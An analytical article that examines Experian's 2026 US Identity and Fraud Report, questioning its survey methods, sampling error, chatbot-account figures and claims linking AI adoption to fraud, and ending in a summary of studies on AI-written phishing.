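# Experian's 2026 Identity and Fraud Report: does AI adoption raise fraud risk?

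## What did Experian publish, and what do its terms mean?

Experian's U.S. Identity and Fraud Report is an annual publication that covers online fraud in the United States and how businesses verify their customers' identities. Experian released the eleventh edition on 19 August 2026. It draws on two surveys from April 2026, one of more than 2,000 consumers and one of more than 200 businesses. Much of it concerns artificial intelligence (AI), which shoppers use for convenience, companies use to catch fraud and criminals use to commit it.

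Experian is best known as a credit bureau, a company that collects records of how people borrow and repay and supplies them to lenders. Morningstar's *Experian PLC*, a profile for investors, lists it among the leading bureaus in North America and the United Kingdom. Experian's *Full-year results FY26* (2026) reports revenue of about $8.4 billion for the year to 31 March 2026. Some of that revenue comes from selling fraud prevention and identity checks, so the company has a commercial interest in how seriously its readers take fraud.

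### Seven chapters and a thesis

The 2026 edition, Experian's *Navigating fraud, AI and the future of digital trust* (2026), has seven chapters in about thirty pages. The first presents fraud as a constant cost of doing business online, whereas companies once saw it as a series of separate events, such as a forged check or a stolen card. The second describes a change in criminals' methods, and the report's argument depends on this change. Chapters 3 to 5 cover the customer's side of security: how businesses recognise people, how much delay people will accept for protection, and how much control they want over their data. Chapter 6 is about AI. Chapter 7 is about agentic commerce, meaning buying and selling in which AI agents (software that carries out tasks for a person with little supervision) choose, order or pay. Every chapter lists steps for "business leaders", and on the back page Experian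 invites them to contact it about its products. The format is established. Lee (2025) introduced the tenth edition on the company's website in *Experian's U.S. Identity & Fraud Report*. That edition also drew on about 2,000 consumers and 200 businesses, and its theme was also trust.

Experian argues that fraud is moving from theft to deception. By theft it means familiar risks such as stolen card details, unauthorized charges and hijacked accounts, which it says remain important. It sees imitation growing alongside them, with criminals copying the signals people use to decide whether something is real, such as the look of an email, a voice on the telephone, a company's website or a scanned document. Because a suspicious payment may be only the last step in a long chain of manipulation, Experian concludes that checking for odd transactions will not be enough and that businesses must also assess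 the message, the device, the document and the person.

AI plays a smaller part in this argument than the coverage might suggest. Experian treats imitation as the underlying problem and AI as something that speeds it up, writing that AI "is accelerating this shift, but the broader issue is authenticity". Chapter 6 also presents AI as a defence, because the same technology can sift large numbers of signals, flag anomalies and detect doctored documents. Experian's slides for a webinar also called *Navigating fraud, AI and the future of digital trust* (2026) present both roles under the heading "AI: friend and foe".

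Neither half of the thesis estimates how much fraud AI causes. Fraud can shift from theft to deception whether the total rises, falls or stays the same.

### Where the claim about AI adoption comes from

The polling firm HarrisX conducted both surveys in April. Burrows (2026), in *2026 U.S. Identity and Fraud Report*, summarised the results on Experian's website and offered the full document for download. The post is dated 5 August, so the report seems to have been available two weeks before the press release of 19 August. Trade coverage followed the release and continued into September, when Sandle (2026), in *Q&A*, covered the subject for the news site Digital Journal.

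Experian (2026) led its press release with what it called an "AI trust gap", meaning that people use AI when it is convenient but hold back when more is at stake. In the consumer survey, 31% had already used AI tools to shop or transact online, while 17% were comfortable relying on AI for decisions about financial services. This gap concerns attitudes and could exist even if no AI user had ever lost money to a criminal. In the release's opening sentence, Experian also describes AI as transforming the digital economy "while simultaneously creating new opportunities for fraud". Experian attributes these opportunities to AI itself and does not write that people's adoption of AI is the source of the fraud.

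The Paypers, a news site for the payments industry, took that further step on 24 August with a headline linking AI adoption to rising fraud exposure. The page summary described AI adoption among consumers and businesses as reshaping fraud risk, whereas Burrows's summary described fraud, AI and digital identity as reshaping "trust". The article repeats figures from the press release and adds none. It does not compare people or firms that had adopted AI with those that had not, and one would want at least that comparison before connecting adoption with exposure.

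Other outlets chose different headlines for the same material. Help Net Security's *AI is making fraud harder to spot and identity harder to prove* is about detection. Auto Remarketing's *Experian ID & fraud report highlights trust gap still separating consumers & businesses* kept the focus on the trust gap, but described it as between consumers and businesses rather than consumers and AI.

The Paypers had some basis for connecting AI adoption with fraud. One heading in Burrows's post is "AI is fueling a new generation of scams". In January 2026 Experian had also announced its Future of Fraud Forecast, with a subtitle about how "technology adoption is fueling sophisticated scams". The forecast is separate from the August report and lists five expected threats, and its opening lines describe fraudsters adopting technology. Experian has therefore said plainly that criminals' use of AI feeds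 fraud. In its August headline, The Paypers applied that claim to consumers and businesses, the groups Experian surveyed.

### The kinds of fraud

Any link between AI and fraud will depend on the kind of fraud, and Experian's report has no glossary. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has published definitions for the payments industry that first classify fraud by who moved the money. A payment is authorised if a legitimate owner or user of the account entered or requested it, and unauthorised if it came from a third party with no right to move the money. The first two rows below follow that division, and the other four describe ways of gaining access to the money.

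| Kind of fraud | What happens | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Scam (authorised fraud) | A criminal deceives the victim into making the payment | A caller posing as the bank's security department persuades a customer to move her savings to a "secure" account |
| Unauthorised fraud | A criminal takes money without the account holder's consent | Someone buys a television with a stolen card number |
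| Account takeover | A criminal gains control of someone's existing account | A thief logs in to a shopping account with a leaked password and orders goods to a new address |
| New-account fraud | A criminal opens an account with a stolen or synthetic identity | A thief takes out a credit card with a stranger's name and Social Security number |
| Synthetic identity | A criminal assembles an invented person from real and made-up details | A real Social Security number, a false name and a fresh email address together obtain a loan that nobody repays |
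| First-party fraud | A customer deceives a business under their own identity | A shopper receives a pair of shoes, reports that they never came and collects a refund |

Synthetic identities are more a tool than a separate way of stealing, and new-account fraud is an obvious use for them. The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud Defined* gives a definition developed by twelve fraud experts. It distinguishes primary elements, which normally identify one person (a name, a date of birth, a Social Security number), from supplemental elements, which only make an identity more believable (such as a postal address or a phone number). Its list of common uses includes "fraud for living", in which someone invents an identity to get a job, a flat or a bank account but intends to pay the bills, so the deception does not always lead to a loss.

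First-party fraud, unlike the other types, involves no impersonation. Experian's *Fraudsters exploit blind spots in traditional first-party fraud models* extends the term to people who misstate their income or borrow with no intention of repaying. The retail version is also called friendly fraud. O'Reilly's *Chapter 10. First-Party Fraud (aka Friendly Fraud) and Refund Fraud* describes a common form, in which the buyer keeps the goods but disputes the card charge. The victim is a business, so surveys of consumer losses do not measure it.

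The categories also overlap. In the Federal Reserve's *Using the FraudClassifier and ScamClassifier Models Together*, a man named Zack gets a text that seems to come from his bank, follows the link and enters his login details. Later he finds payments that he never made. The Federal Reserve counts this as both an account takeover that led to unauthorised payments and a scam, which it defines as any "use of deception or manipulation intended to achieve financial gain". Under the table's narrower definition it is not a scam, because Zack did not make the payments himself. The Federal Reserve's *Payments Security* describes a case that involves both an unauthorised transaction and an authorised one. A fake lender obtains a loan applicant's online banking login, a fraudulent deposit appears in his account, and the "lender" then tricks him into sending money on.

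These cases complicate Experian's slogan. Zack suffered a theft carried out by deception. The distinction between theft and deception therefore does not match the distinction between unauthorised and authorised fraud, and better tools for deceiving people could increase both kinds of fraud. Phishing, which means imitating a trusted sender to obtain money or credentials, can lead to either kind.

AI-enabled fraud is fraud of any kind in which AI made the message, voice, image, document or automated action that deceived the victim, so it is not a seventh kind either. A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered audio, image or video that passes for a real person. It might persuade a grandmother to send money, which is a scam, or get a thief past the identity check for a new bank account.

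### Whose adoption?

AI adoption can mean that consumers, businesses or criminals start using AI tools. How adoption could raise fraud risk depends on which group is adopting.

Consumer adoption of AI ranges from asking a chatbot for recipes to letting an agent spend money, and exposure to fraud differs greatly between the two. Adoption would directly increase fraud if people who use AI tools lost more to it than similar people who do not. Experian's chapter on agentic commerce describes how that might happen: criminals could impersonate a legitimate agent, compromise one that a customer has authorised, or exploit loose rules about what an agent may do.

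AI adoption can also raise fraud risk indirectly. Kathleen Peters, Experian's chief innovation officer, told Fortune (2026) in January that companies can no longer simply stop bot traffic and now have to determine whether each bot is good or malicious. As more shoppers use AI agents, criminals can hide their bots among more legitimate automated traffic. The resulting losses might fall on a shop or on a cardholder who has never used an AI tool, so a comparison of AI users with non-users would miss them.

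Experian asked companies about their use of AI in managing fraud, including machine learning, which learns patterns from past data and has long been used to score transactions, and generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or code. Companies buy these tools to reduce fraud, so one would expect adoption by businesses to lower fraud risk. It would raise the risk only if the tools worked worse than the checks they replaced or gave criminals something new to attack, such as a customer service chatbot that can change account details. Comparing companies' AI adoption with their recorded fraud can be misleading. A company with better detection may record more fraud while suffering less, and a company with mounting losses has good reason to buy more AI, in which case the fraud came first.

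AI adoption is most plausibly linked to fraud when the adopters are criminals, but neither of Experian's surveys could observe this directly, because criminals were not among the respondents. Criminals' use of AI does not by itself increase fraud. If a criminal who used to write phishing emails by hand has a chatbot write them, with the same success, the count of AI-enabled fraud rises but total fraud does not. The total grows only if AI makes each attempt more likely to succeed, lets the same people make more attempts, or draws in people who would otherwise not have tried. Singal (2026) reports in *AI may be creating new fraudsters, not just enabling existing ones* that research by the identity verification company Socure points to the third of these, with offenders targeting more businesses and exploiting genuine identities to get past traditional checks. If those identities are the offenders'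 own, this is first-party fraud, and some of the criminals adopting AI are also ordinary customers.

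## How was the survey done, and how precise are its figures?

Experian describes its method on one page near the end of the report. HarrisX asked about 2,000 consumers about their online dealings and security expectations, and about 200 businesses how they manage fraud and identify customers. The surveys therefore cover AI adoption by consumers and businesses, but Experian has only the impressions of the people and companies that criminals target as evidence of adoption by criminals.

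The consumers were between 18 and 69 years old, so the survey leaves out people aged 70 or over, a group that is important to research on scams. Experian sorted the consumers into four age bands and three income bands (under $50,000, $50,000 to $99,999, and $100,000 or more). The businesses had revenue ranging from $10 million to more than $1 billion, so the results do not cover small shops or sole traders. They included retail banks, fintechs (financial technology companies), electronics firms and payment providers.

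### What Experian has not published

Experian has not released the questionnaire, the exact number of respondents or any account of how HarrisX found them. It also does not say whether people answered online or by telephone, how large the margins of error are, or whether it weighted the answers, which means counting some people more heavily so that the sample matches the population. Experian named HarrisX only in the webinar slides and the press release, not in the report.

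Almost none of this had appeared by early December 2026. Burrows gives a more exact share of consumers who lost money to online fraud in the summary on Experian's website (19%, compared with "nearly 1 in 5" in the report), but adds nothing about the method. Experian mentions "quantitative and qualitative research" on the accompanying download page, but the report contains no account of interviews or focus groups.

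### Sampling error

We can still estimate how much chance alone might have shifted the results. If HarrisX had drawn simple random samples, the 95% margin of error for a share *p* among *n* respondents would be 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). In about 95 of 100 repeated surveys, the result would fall within that distance of the true share. The margin is widest when *p* is 50%.

| Group | Respondents | Widest 95% margin |
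|---|---|---|
| All consumers | 2,000 | ±2 points |
| All businesses | 200 | ±7 points |
| One business sector | 30 | ±18 points |

The headline consumer figures are therefore fairly precise by this measure. The share of consumers who lost money, reported as 19%, could be between 17% and 21%. Among businesses, 60% reported higher fraud losses than in previous years, with a range of 53% to 67%, so a majority is still likely. The rankings are less reliable. Experian calls AI-generated phishing the leading AI-enabled risk for businesses, at 53%, but it leads AI-assisted first-party fraud, at 51%, by only about four companies.

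Experian does not give the number of companies in each sector, but it can be inferred from the percentages, assuming Experian did not weight the answers. In the chart of AI-enabled fraud risks, the shares for retail banks are 10, 23, 27, 37, 40, 47, 57 and 70%. These match whole numbers of companies out of 30 (3, 7, 8, 11, 12, 14, 17 and 21), and no other base below 60 yields all eight after rounding. The banks' answers about their own use of AI also fit, at 12, 10, 6 and 2 companies, which add up to 30. The shares for digital-only retailers, retailers with both shops and websites, and consumer technology companies fit a base of 30 too.

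In a group of 30, one company's answer moves the result by more than three points. In Experian's chart, 70% of retail banks named AI-assisted first-party fraud as a risk, against 47% of retailers with shops and websites. Those shares are 21 and 14 companies, and the 23-point gap is within the margin of error for a difference between two groups of this size, which is about 24 points.

The overall business figures also depend on how many businesses HarrisX recruited from each sector. In Experian's slides, 30% of all businesses name synthetic identities as a risk, yet only one of the seven sectors in the report's chart is below 30%. Either sectors missing from the chart, such as payment providers, lowered the overall figure, or Experian applied weights after all.

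Some of the consumer breakdowns may be based on even fewer people. Experian charts ten kinds of new account opened by people aged 18 to 24, and the ten shares take only four values: 17, 22, 28 and 33%. These match 3, 4, 5 and 6 people out of 18. The shares for other age groups vary much more, as one would expect if those groups were larger. If the base is 18, the margin of error is about 23 percentage points, and the chart provides almost no information about which accounts young adults open.

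### Who joins an online panel

The formula holds only for random samples, in which everyone has a known chance of selection. According to HarrisX's *Our Partners*, HarrisX and The Harris Poll, another polling firm, conduct their monthly Harvard CAPS poll online. Experian's surveys were probably online too. If the respondents came from an opt-in panel, as is common, they had volunteered to answer surveys, usually for a reward, so nobody can calculate their chance of selection.

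*Opt-in Online Research* (Langer, 2026) quotes the American Association for Public Opinion Research as saying that a margin of error may itself mislead for such samples. Experian may therefore have had a good reason to print no margins, but it would then have more reason to explain how HarrisX recruited people. It is safest to treat the margins above as a best case.

Weighting corrects some of the bias in an opt-in sample, but differences can remain. The Harris Poll's *Customizing Weighting Schemes for Online Opt In Samples* (2023) reports that an opt-in sample still differed from a benchmark survey on volunteering and party affiliation after demographic weighting. People who join panels may also spend more time online than most people and be more comfortable giving details to strangers, which could affect both their use of AI and their exposure to fraud.

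Some respondents do not answer honestly at all. Pew Research Center has blamed these "bogus respondents", who rush through surveys for the reward, for large errors in opt-in samples, especially on rare behaviours. Many of them claim to be young or Hispanic. Pew Research Center (2023) gave one questionnaire to 29,937 adults in three opt-in samples and three samples from randomly recruited panels. The opt-in samples' errors for young and Hispanic adults were on average nearly twice as large as for the general population. Pollsters have no simple remedy. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) reports that one of three screening methods, matching respondents to voter records, increased the error because it removed genuine people.

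Random answers distort the figures for rare events most. If 5% of respondents clicked at random and half of them ticked "yes", a true rate of 15% would appear as nearly 17%, while a true rate of 2% would appear as more than 4%, over twice the real figure.

AI-generated answers may add to the problem. The DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025) reprints the abstract of a paper by Sean Westwood, who built an automated respondent that could produce survey data and called the threat to online surveys potentially existential. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that this overstates the threat, but they accept that survey contamination is real and substantial. One of them works for Prolific, which recruits people for online studies. Nobody has shown that AI-generated answers affected Experian's results.

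A rival's survey lends some support to Experian's headline figure of 19%. In TransUnion's *H1 2026 Update to the Top Fraud Trends Report* (2026), one in six American consumers, or about 17%, said they had lost money to digital fraud in the past year. But TransUnion, like Experian, is a credit bureau that sells fraud prevention, and two surveys with similar methods could share the same errors.

### What people can report

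Even with a perfect sample, Experian's figures would depend on what people remember and choose to say. Some people forget small losses, which lowers the estimate. Others "telescope", placing an event from eighteen months ago within the past year, which raises it. Experian has no bank records to check how far these errors cancel out. Its list of "fraud events" also includes fake news and false advertising, which many people would not call fraud.

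It is even harder for respondents to report whether AI played a part. Someone who receives a phishing email can only guess whether a chatbot wrote it. A fraud manager may have better evidence, but the survey still measures that manager's judgment. The 60% figure for losses is also based on what respondents said about their companies, not on audited accounts. It counts companies rather than dollars. If losses rose slightly at 60 of 100 companies and fell steeply at the other 40, total losses could fall while Experian's figure stayed at 60%.

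HarrisX did not follow the same consumers from one edition to the next, so the survey cannot show whether a person began using AI before or after losing money to fraud. It can give a reasonable picture of how many people have tried AI shopping tools, what they worry about and which security checks annoy them.

### What researchers say about cybercrime surveys

In the best-known critique, *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley concluded that "no faith whatever" could be placed in the findings of the surveys they examined. They mainly criticized estimates of total losses. Most people lose nothing and a few lose a great deal, so a handful of answers can determine the result. In a survey of 1,000 people projected onto a population of 200 million, every dollar a respondent claims adds $200,000 to the national total, and a single unverified loss of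 $50,000 adds $10 billion. Researchers on a 2006 survey for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, discarded two doubtful answers that would have added $37.3 billion and roughly tripled the estimate.

This objection mostly doesn't apply to Experian's survey, because Experian reports shares of respondents and doesn't use them to estimate national losses. One false answer among 2,000 changes a share by 0.05 percentage points, no matter how large a loss the respondent invents.

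Florêncio and Herley's argument that victims may be more likely to respond does apply. If a share *v* of the population are victims, and victims are *k* times as likely as others to take part, the victim rate among respondents will be *kv*/(*kv* + 1 − *v*). If the true rate is 10% and victims are twice as likely to respond, the survey rate will be 18%, close to what Experian found. Florêncio and Herley suspected this bias in a 2007 phishing survey by the research firm Gartner, whose victim rate was ten times higher than estimates made without surveys. Panel members often agree to take a survey before they know its subject, which should limit the effect, but Experian hasn't published the information needed to check this.

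They would also give no weight to any survey whose methods are undisclosed, which would rule out Experian's entirely. Shostack (2011), in *Sex, Lies & Cybercrime Surveys*, offers a milder standard. He had co-written a book that called security surveys too flawed to serve as evidence, but he proposed a small exception, based on the difference between what respondents know and what they think. A fraud manager knows whether the company uses passwords, but can only give an opinion on whether deepfakes are a growing danger. Much of Experian's material on criminals' use of AI is opinion of this kind.

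### Experian's stake in the answers

Florêncio and Herley cite earlier researchers who warned that security vendors have a vested interest in how cybercrime statistics turn out. Experian sells the kinds of tools its report recommends, and people who download the report can tick a box to hear from a sales adviser and receive a free fraud assessment. In the press release, Experian (2026) promoted Experian Agent Trust, a new product for verifying AI agents, and said its tools had helped clients avoid an estimated $19 billion in fraud losses in 2025.

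None of this means that anyone altered the data, but a company can also influence a survey through the questions it asks and the results it chooses to chart. Outsiders cannot judge either without the questionnaire. *Measuring Cybercrime and Cyberdeviance in Surveys* (Buil-Gil, Trajtenberg and Aebi, 2025) finds that private organisations often say little about their methods and seldom release data on individual incidents. Official surveys of businesses are also much larger. The British one in that review covered 1,419 businesses and the Canadian one 12,158.

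There are reasons to trust the survey. Experian handles fraud every day and knows which questions to ask, and it left the fieldwork to an outside pollster with its own reputation to protect. Surveys also capture fraud that never enters official records. Buil-Gil and colleagues cite British data for 2019–20 in which victims reported only 13% of cyber-enabled frauds to the authorities. They regard surveys, despite their faults, as the best available complement to official statistics.

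Experian repeats the study every year. Experian (2024) describes surveys of about the same size, and Experian's *Traversing trust, technology, and the shifting identity landscape* (2025) uses the same age and income bands. Older editions are less comparable. Experian's *Over Half of Consumers Feel They're More of a Fraud Target Than a Year Ago* (2023) draws its businesses from all of North America, and Digital Journal's *Consumers concerned about interacting with businesses online* describes a global edition with 6,500 consumers and 650 businesses in 13 countries.

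Repeating the survey each year reveals trends only when the changes are too large to be explained by chance. In 2025, 70% of businesses were increasing their fraud budgets, and in 2026, 77% expected to do so. With about 200 companies in each survey, the margin of error for that difference is roughly nine points, so the seven-point rise may be due to chance. The 2026 figure is also in doubt, because Experian put it at 74% in the webinar and does not explain why it gave two numbers for the same survey.

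The discrepancy is small, about six companies, but it suggests loose editing, as does an age band that the report's charts label 25–29 instead of 25–39. Experian makes more serious mistakes elsewhere. It presents a share of people as a share of new accounts in its chatbot figure, describes its 80% figure for businesses' use of AI too broadly, and gives conflicting growth rates for fraud losses.

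## What does the report say about consumers' use of AI and their experience of fraud?

Experian found that 19% of consumers had lost money to online fraud in the past 12 months and another 15% reported an attempt that failed, so about two in three reported neither. Experian doesn't give the amounts lost, so someone who lost $20 to a fake shop counts the same as someone who lost their savings. It also doesn't say whether a loss still counts if the bank refunded it.

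Among victims, 72% said the experience made them feel more vulnerable. If "victims" means the people who lost money, about 380 people answered this question, and the margin of error is at least four or five points. Experian suggests that customers who feel exposed may share less information and lose patience with unclear security steps. This is plausible, but the report has no data on what victims did afterwards.

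### What people encounter and what they fear

The webinar slides list the five events that consumers encountered most and the five that worried them most. The table combines the two lists and adds one figure from the press release, for encounters with fraudulent bank transactions.

| Event | Encountered in the past year | Named as a concern |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails, texts or calls | 26% | outside the top five |
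| False information or advertising | 19% | outside the top five |
| Package delivery scams | 16% | outside the top five |
| Stolen card information | 16% | 53% |
| Unauthorized card charges | 15% | 45% |
| Fraudulent bank transactions | 15% | 45% |
| Online privacy | outside the top five | 53% |
| Identity theft | outside the top five | 57% |

The 26% figure for phishing looks far too low. Anyone with an email address or a mobile phone is likely to receive several fraudulent messages in a year, and Experian calls such attempts "part of the background noise of digital life". Most people probably delete these messages and don't think of them as fraud when answering a survey. Others may have answered a phishing message without learning that it was fake. People are more likely to remember a stolen card number, because they usually have to call the bank and get a new card. The survey therefore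 probably understates phishing more than it understates card theft.

It is also unclear which group the 26% figure for phishing describes. In the report, it is a share of "consumers who encountered fraud events in the past year". In the press release, Experian calls phishing the most common incident, at 26%, and mentions no narrower group. If half of all consumers had encountered fraud, 26% of that half would be only 13% of all consumers. The published numbers fit both readings, and under either one the figure doesn't show how many people receive phishing messages.

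The press release describes the second most common event only as "fake advertising", but the category in the report also includes fake news. Readers of the release could not know that some respondents may have been thinking of a dubious news story.

High-income consumers were more likely than low-income consumers to report most types of fraud. Delivery scams were reported by 23% of high-income consumers and 12% of low-income consumers, and fake customer support by 20% and 13%. In both groups, 27% reported phishing.

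In the webinar, Experian said that what people fear most "isn't what they encounter most". The clearest case is identity theft, which 57% worry about but which is not among the five most encountered events. Phishing is a method and identity theft is one of its possible results, so a person can delete phishing emails every week and still reasonably fear identity theft. People also worry about how bad an event would be, not just how often it happens. And identity theft can stay hidden for months, until a lender writes about a loan the victim never took out, which would keep it low on any list of events that people remember.

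### Awareness of AI scams

Most consumers have heard that criminals use AI. Fake images or videos are the best-known form, at 60%, followed by AI-generated phishing (53%), cloned voices (47%), impersonation of friends or family (45%) and chatbots that pose as companies (44%). Only 15% had heard of none of these.

Among low-income consumers, 23% had heard of no AI scams, compared with 5% of high-income consumers. The gaps in awareness of individual scams are smaller, at 11 points for fake images and four for phishing. Among those who had heard of at least one scam, low-income and high-income consumers were about equally likely to know about fake images (73% and 71%) and cloned voices (56% and 54%). This suggests that a warning campaign would do more good by reaching people who have heard of no AI scams than by giving more detail to those who already know of some.

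More than half of consumers (56%) are extremely or very concerned about AI scams, and nearly half feel more like a target for fraud than they did a year ago. These answers measure how people feel, which may not match their experience of fraud. The *2025 Consumer Impact Report* (2025) from the Identity Theft Resource Center, which gives free advice to victims, found that victims widely believe AI already plays a significant role in the crimes against them, and that this belief is even stronger among the general population. People who have not been victims must get that impression from elsewhere, such as the news or warnings from their bank.

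Experian has not published how many of the frauds that consumers encountered involved AI. The report's consumer findings on AI-enabled fraud therefore cover only how many people have heard of it and worry about it.

### The chatbot figure

The report measures consumers' adoption of AI mainly by the 31% who have used AI tools for online purchases or bookings, and by a chatbot figure that Experian describes wrongly. A caption in the AI chapter reads "27% of new account openings were AI chatbot accounts", and the text adds that the figure was 16% in 2025. The slides repeat the claim, and Help Net Security reported it as a share of "consumer-reported account openings".

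The report's own charts rule out the literal reading of this, that more than a quarter of all the accounts people opened were with services such as ChatGPT. The charts give a percentage for each of ten kinds of account opened in the past six months, from streaming services to online games. If these were shares of all accounts opened, they could not add up to more than 100%. They add up to 180% for low-income consumers, 230% for the middle group and 310% for high-income consumers, and to between 142% and 283% across the age groups.

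Totals this high make sense only if each percentage is a share of people, so that someone who opens a streaming account, a payment account and a chatbot account counts in all three. The overall 27% who opened a chatbot account also fits this reading, because it lies between the 18% for low- and middle-income consumers and the 39% for high-income consumers, as an average over people should.

According to Experian's report, 27% of consumers opened a chatbot account within six months. This may overstate the share, because Experian doesn't explain whether the percentage covers all consumers or only those who had opened an account of some kind.

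The charts also allow a rough estimate of the figure described in the caption, the share of new accounts that were for chatbots. If each person opened one account of every kind they named, chatbots would make up 18 of every 180 accounts opened by low-income consumers (10%) and 39 of every 310 opened by high-income consumers (about 13%). The share would be between 8% and 13% in every income and age group, less than half of the published figure.

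The increase from 16% to 27% remains after this correction, provided that HarrisX asked the same question in both years. Chance would rarely produce an 11-point change even if only a little over 100 people had answered each year.

### How many people use AI

Opening an account is a weak measure of AI use. It leaves out a person who joined ChatGPT in 2023 and has used it every day since, but includes someone who signed up in March, asked one question and never used it again.

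It also misses people who use AI inside products they already have, where they don't need to open a chatbot account. Ipsos (2026), a polling firm, asked 2,021 adults in March which AI services they had used in the past week, and about half named at least one. Among users of Google's Gemini, 47% had seen an AI-generated answer at the top of ordinary search results, and 39% had typed a question into the Gemini site or app. Among users of Microsoft's Copilot, 61% had used it within another Microsoft product such as Word or Excel. More than half of Meta AI's users had reached it through WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook or Messenger.

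A Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026 gives a better figure for adoption by consumers. *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 49% use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024. Pew recruits its panel at random, which HarrisX probably did not do, and includes people aged 70 and over. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which covers the same survey, reports that roughly three-quarters of adults aged 65 or over never use chatbots, so the share of users must be higher than 49% among people of the ages Experian surveyed.

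Pew's numbers are also a reason to doubt Experian's. The share of chatbot users rose by 16 points in about 18 months, or around five points every six months, although Pew changed the wording of its question during that time. If 27% of consumers opened a chatbot account in six months, few of them can have been new to chatbots. Many may have added a second service, or registered for one they had already used without an account. Or Experian's respondents may be keener on new technology than the general public.

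Survey results differ more on how often people use AI. Gottfried and colleagues at Pew found that about a quarter of adults use chatbots daily. In the Ipsos poll a few weeks later, only 16% of people who had used AI in the past week, or 8% of all adults, had used it on six or seven days. Much of the difference may be because Pew asked about people's habits, while Ipsos asked about a single week.

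AI use is also growing quickly. The share of US adults who use AI almost daily rose from 8% to 19% by August, according to Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* (2026). SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026) found in May that 65% of adults had used an AI platform in the past week. Experian's April data were therefore probably out of date when it published them.

Income matters in these surveys, as it does in Experian's. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) reports Census Bureau data from June 2025 showing that 40.2% of households earning under $25,000 used AI, compared with 76.7% of those earning $150,000 or more. High-income consumers use more AI and report more of several kinds of fraud, but they also differ from poorer consumers in many other ways, including how much money they have to lose.

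Fraud risk depends more on what people do with AI than on whether they have an account. In the Ipsos poll, 80% of those who had used AI in the past week had at some time used it to look up information or ask for recommendations, which gives criminals little to exploit beyond the chance that the AI gives a bad answer. Only 9% of these users, or under 5% of all adults, had ever used an AI system that completed tasks by itself. They would be the most exposed if criminals began to target AI agents.

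Experian's survey asked the same people about chatbot accounts and fraud losses. Experian could easily compare the loss rates of those who had opened an account and those who had not, but it has not published that comparison.

### Control over personal data

Only 23% of consumers feel they have complete control over how others use their personal data online, while 56% want it. Another 13% feel they have no control, and 3% of consumers are content with none.

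The 33-point gap is the minimum share of people who want more control than they have, because it leaves out anyone who wants to move from "a little" to "some". When asked directly, 64% wanted more control in at least some online activities. Everyday banking came first (57%), followed by browsing without marketers' tracking (54%) and online shopping (52%). Half named applying for a credit card or loan, for which lenders rely on files from credit bureaus such as Experian.

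Respondents didn't have to give anything up to express these wishes, and the published results don't show how many would forgo a discount, or spend ten minutes in a settings menu, to get the control they want. Many are also willing to trade their data for benefits. Fifty-eight percent see value in sharing it, and the strongest reasons to share more are better security (72%) and privacy (70%).

Experian treats control as part of trust, and there is some evidence that worries about data discourage consumers from adopting AI. Gottfried and colleagues asked people who don't use chatbots why they don't. Lack of interest was the most common major reason, cited by six in ten, followed by concerns about data privacy and accuracy. Among all adults, about seven in ten expected AI to make their personal information less secure, and 3% expected AI to make it more secure.

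More control over their data would give consumers only limited protection against fraud. If a customer has a shop delete her address and card number, thieves can steal less of her data from that shop. But deleting them doesn't protect her from criminals who already have her details, or from a caller who persuades her to read out a security code.

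## How do criminals use AI to commit fraud?

Experian asked businesses which kinds of AI-enabled fraud were their main risks. The average company named about three of the seven in this table.

| AI-enabled risk | Businesses naming it | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated phishing | 53% | Fluent, personal messages in any language for a few cents |
| AI-assisted first-party fraud | 51% | False evidence for a claim, such as a photo of damage that never happened |
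| AI-generated document forgery | 45% | Convincing payslips, bills and identity papers without editing skill |
| Automated bot attacks | 40% | Software that behaves more like a human customer |
| Deepfake voice or audio | 37% | Phone calls in the voice of someone the victim knows |
| Deepfake video or images | 35% | A false face for a video call or an identity check |
| Synthetic identities | 30% (webinar slides) | Consistent details for many invented people at once |

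The figure for synthetic identities comes from Experian's webinar slides, because the report gives only sector figures for that risk, from 27% to 41%.

Most companies reported some impact, according to Experian. The share reporting none ranged from 0% of fintechs to 17% of retailers with both shops and websites. These answers do not measure how much money criminals make from each method. The evidence is strongest for phishing, partly because researchers can test it by sending people a harmless link and counting the clicks.

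### Phishing

Criminals who used phishing once had to choose between sending one generic message to thousands of people, most of whom would ignore it, and researching one person to write a message tailored to them, which is called spear phishing. A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, can research thousands of people and write each one a tailored message. It also writes fluently in languages the criminal doesn't speak, so clumsy grammar is no longer a reliable warning sign.

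In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) tested AI-written and human-written phishing emails on 7,741 employees of a German university. Given only an email address, their software searched the web for the person, summarised the results in a profile and wrote a personalised email. Recipients clicked on 10.0% of these emails, compared with about 4% of generic emails, whether written by AI or a person. They clicked on 24.2% of about 100 emails that an experienced researcher had personalised by hand.

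*AI Goes Phishing*, a summary by BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind the study, says AI-generated phishing is three times as effective as generic phishing, but later gives a factor of 2.4. Both figures are probably too high, because every AI-personalised email went to someone with information about them online, while most of the generic emails went to people for whom the researchers had found nothing. The researchers also sent generic emails to about 600 people who had information online, and roughly 6% of them clicked. Among comparable people, personalisation therefore raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.7.

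People with the most public information about them clicked on only 6.3% of the AI-personalised emails, compared with 12.7% for those with little and 12.1% for those with a moderate amount. Czybik and colleagues found that the LLM tended to paraphrase long profiles and lose the specific details that make a message feel personal. People with large public profiles may also be warier. They clicked slightly less on generic emails too, although that difference could be due to chance.

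A smaller experiment found no gap between AI and human writers. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, divided 101 participants into four groups. The click rate was 12% in the control group, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails and 56% for AI emails with human help. If the groups were of equal size, each had about 25 people and a margin of error of roughly 20 points. The difference between the control group and the other three is too large to be chance, but the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between AI and the experts.

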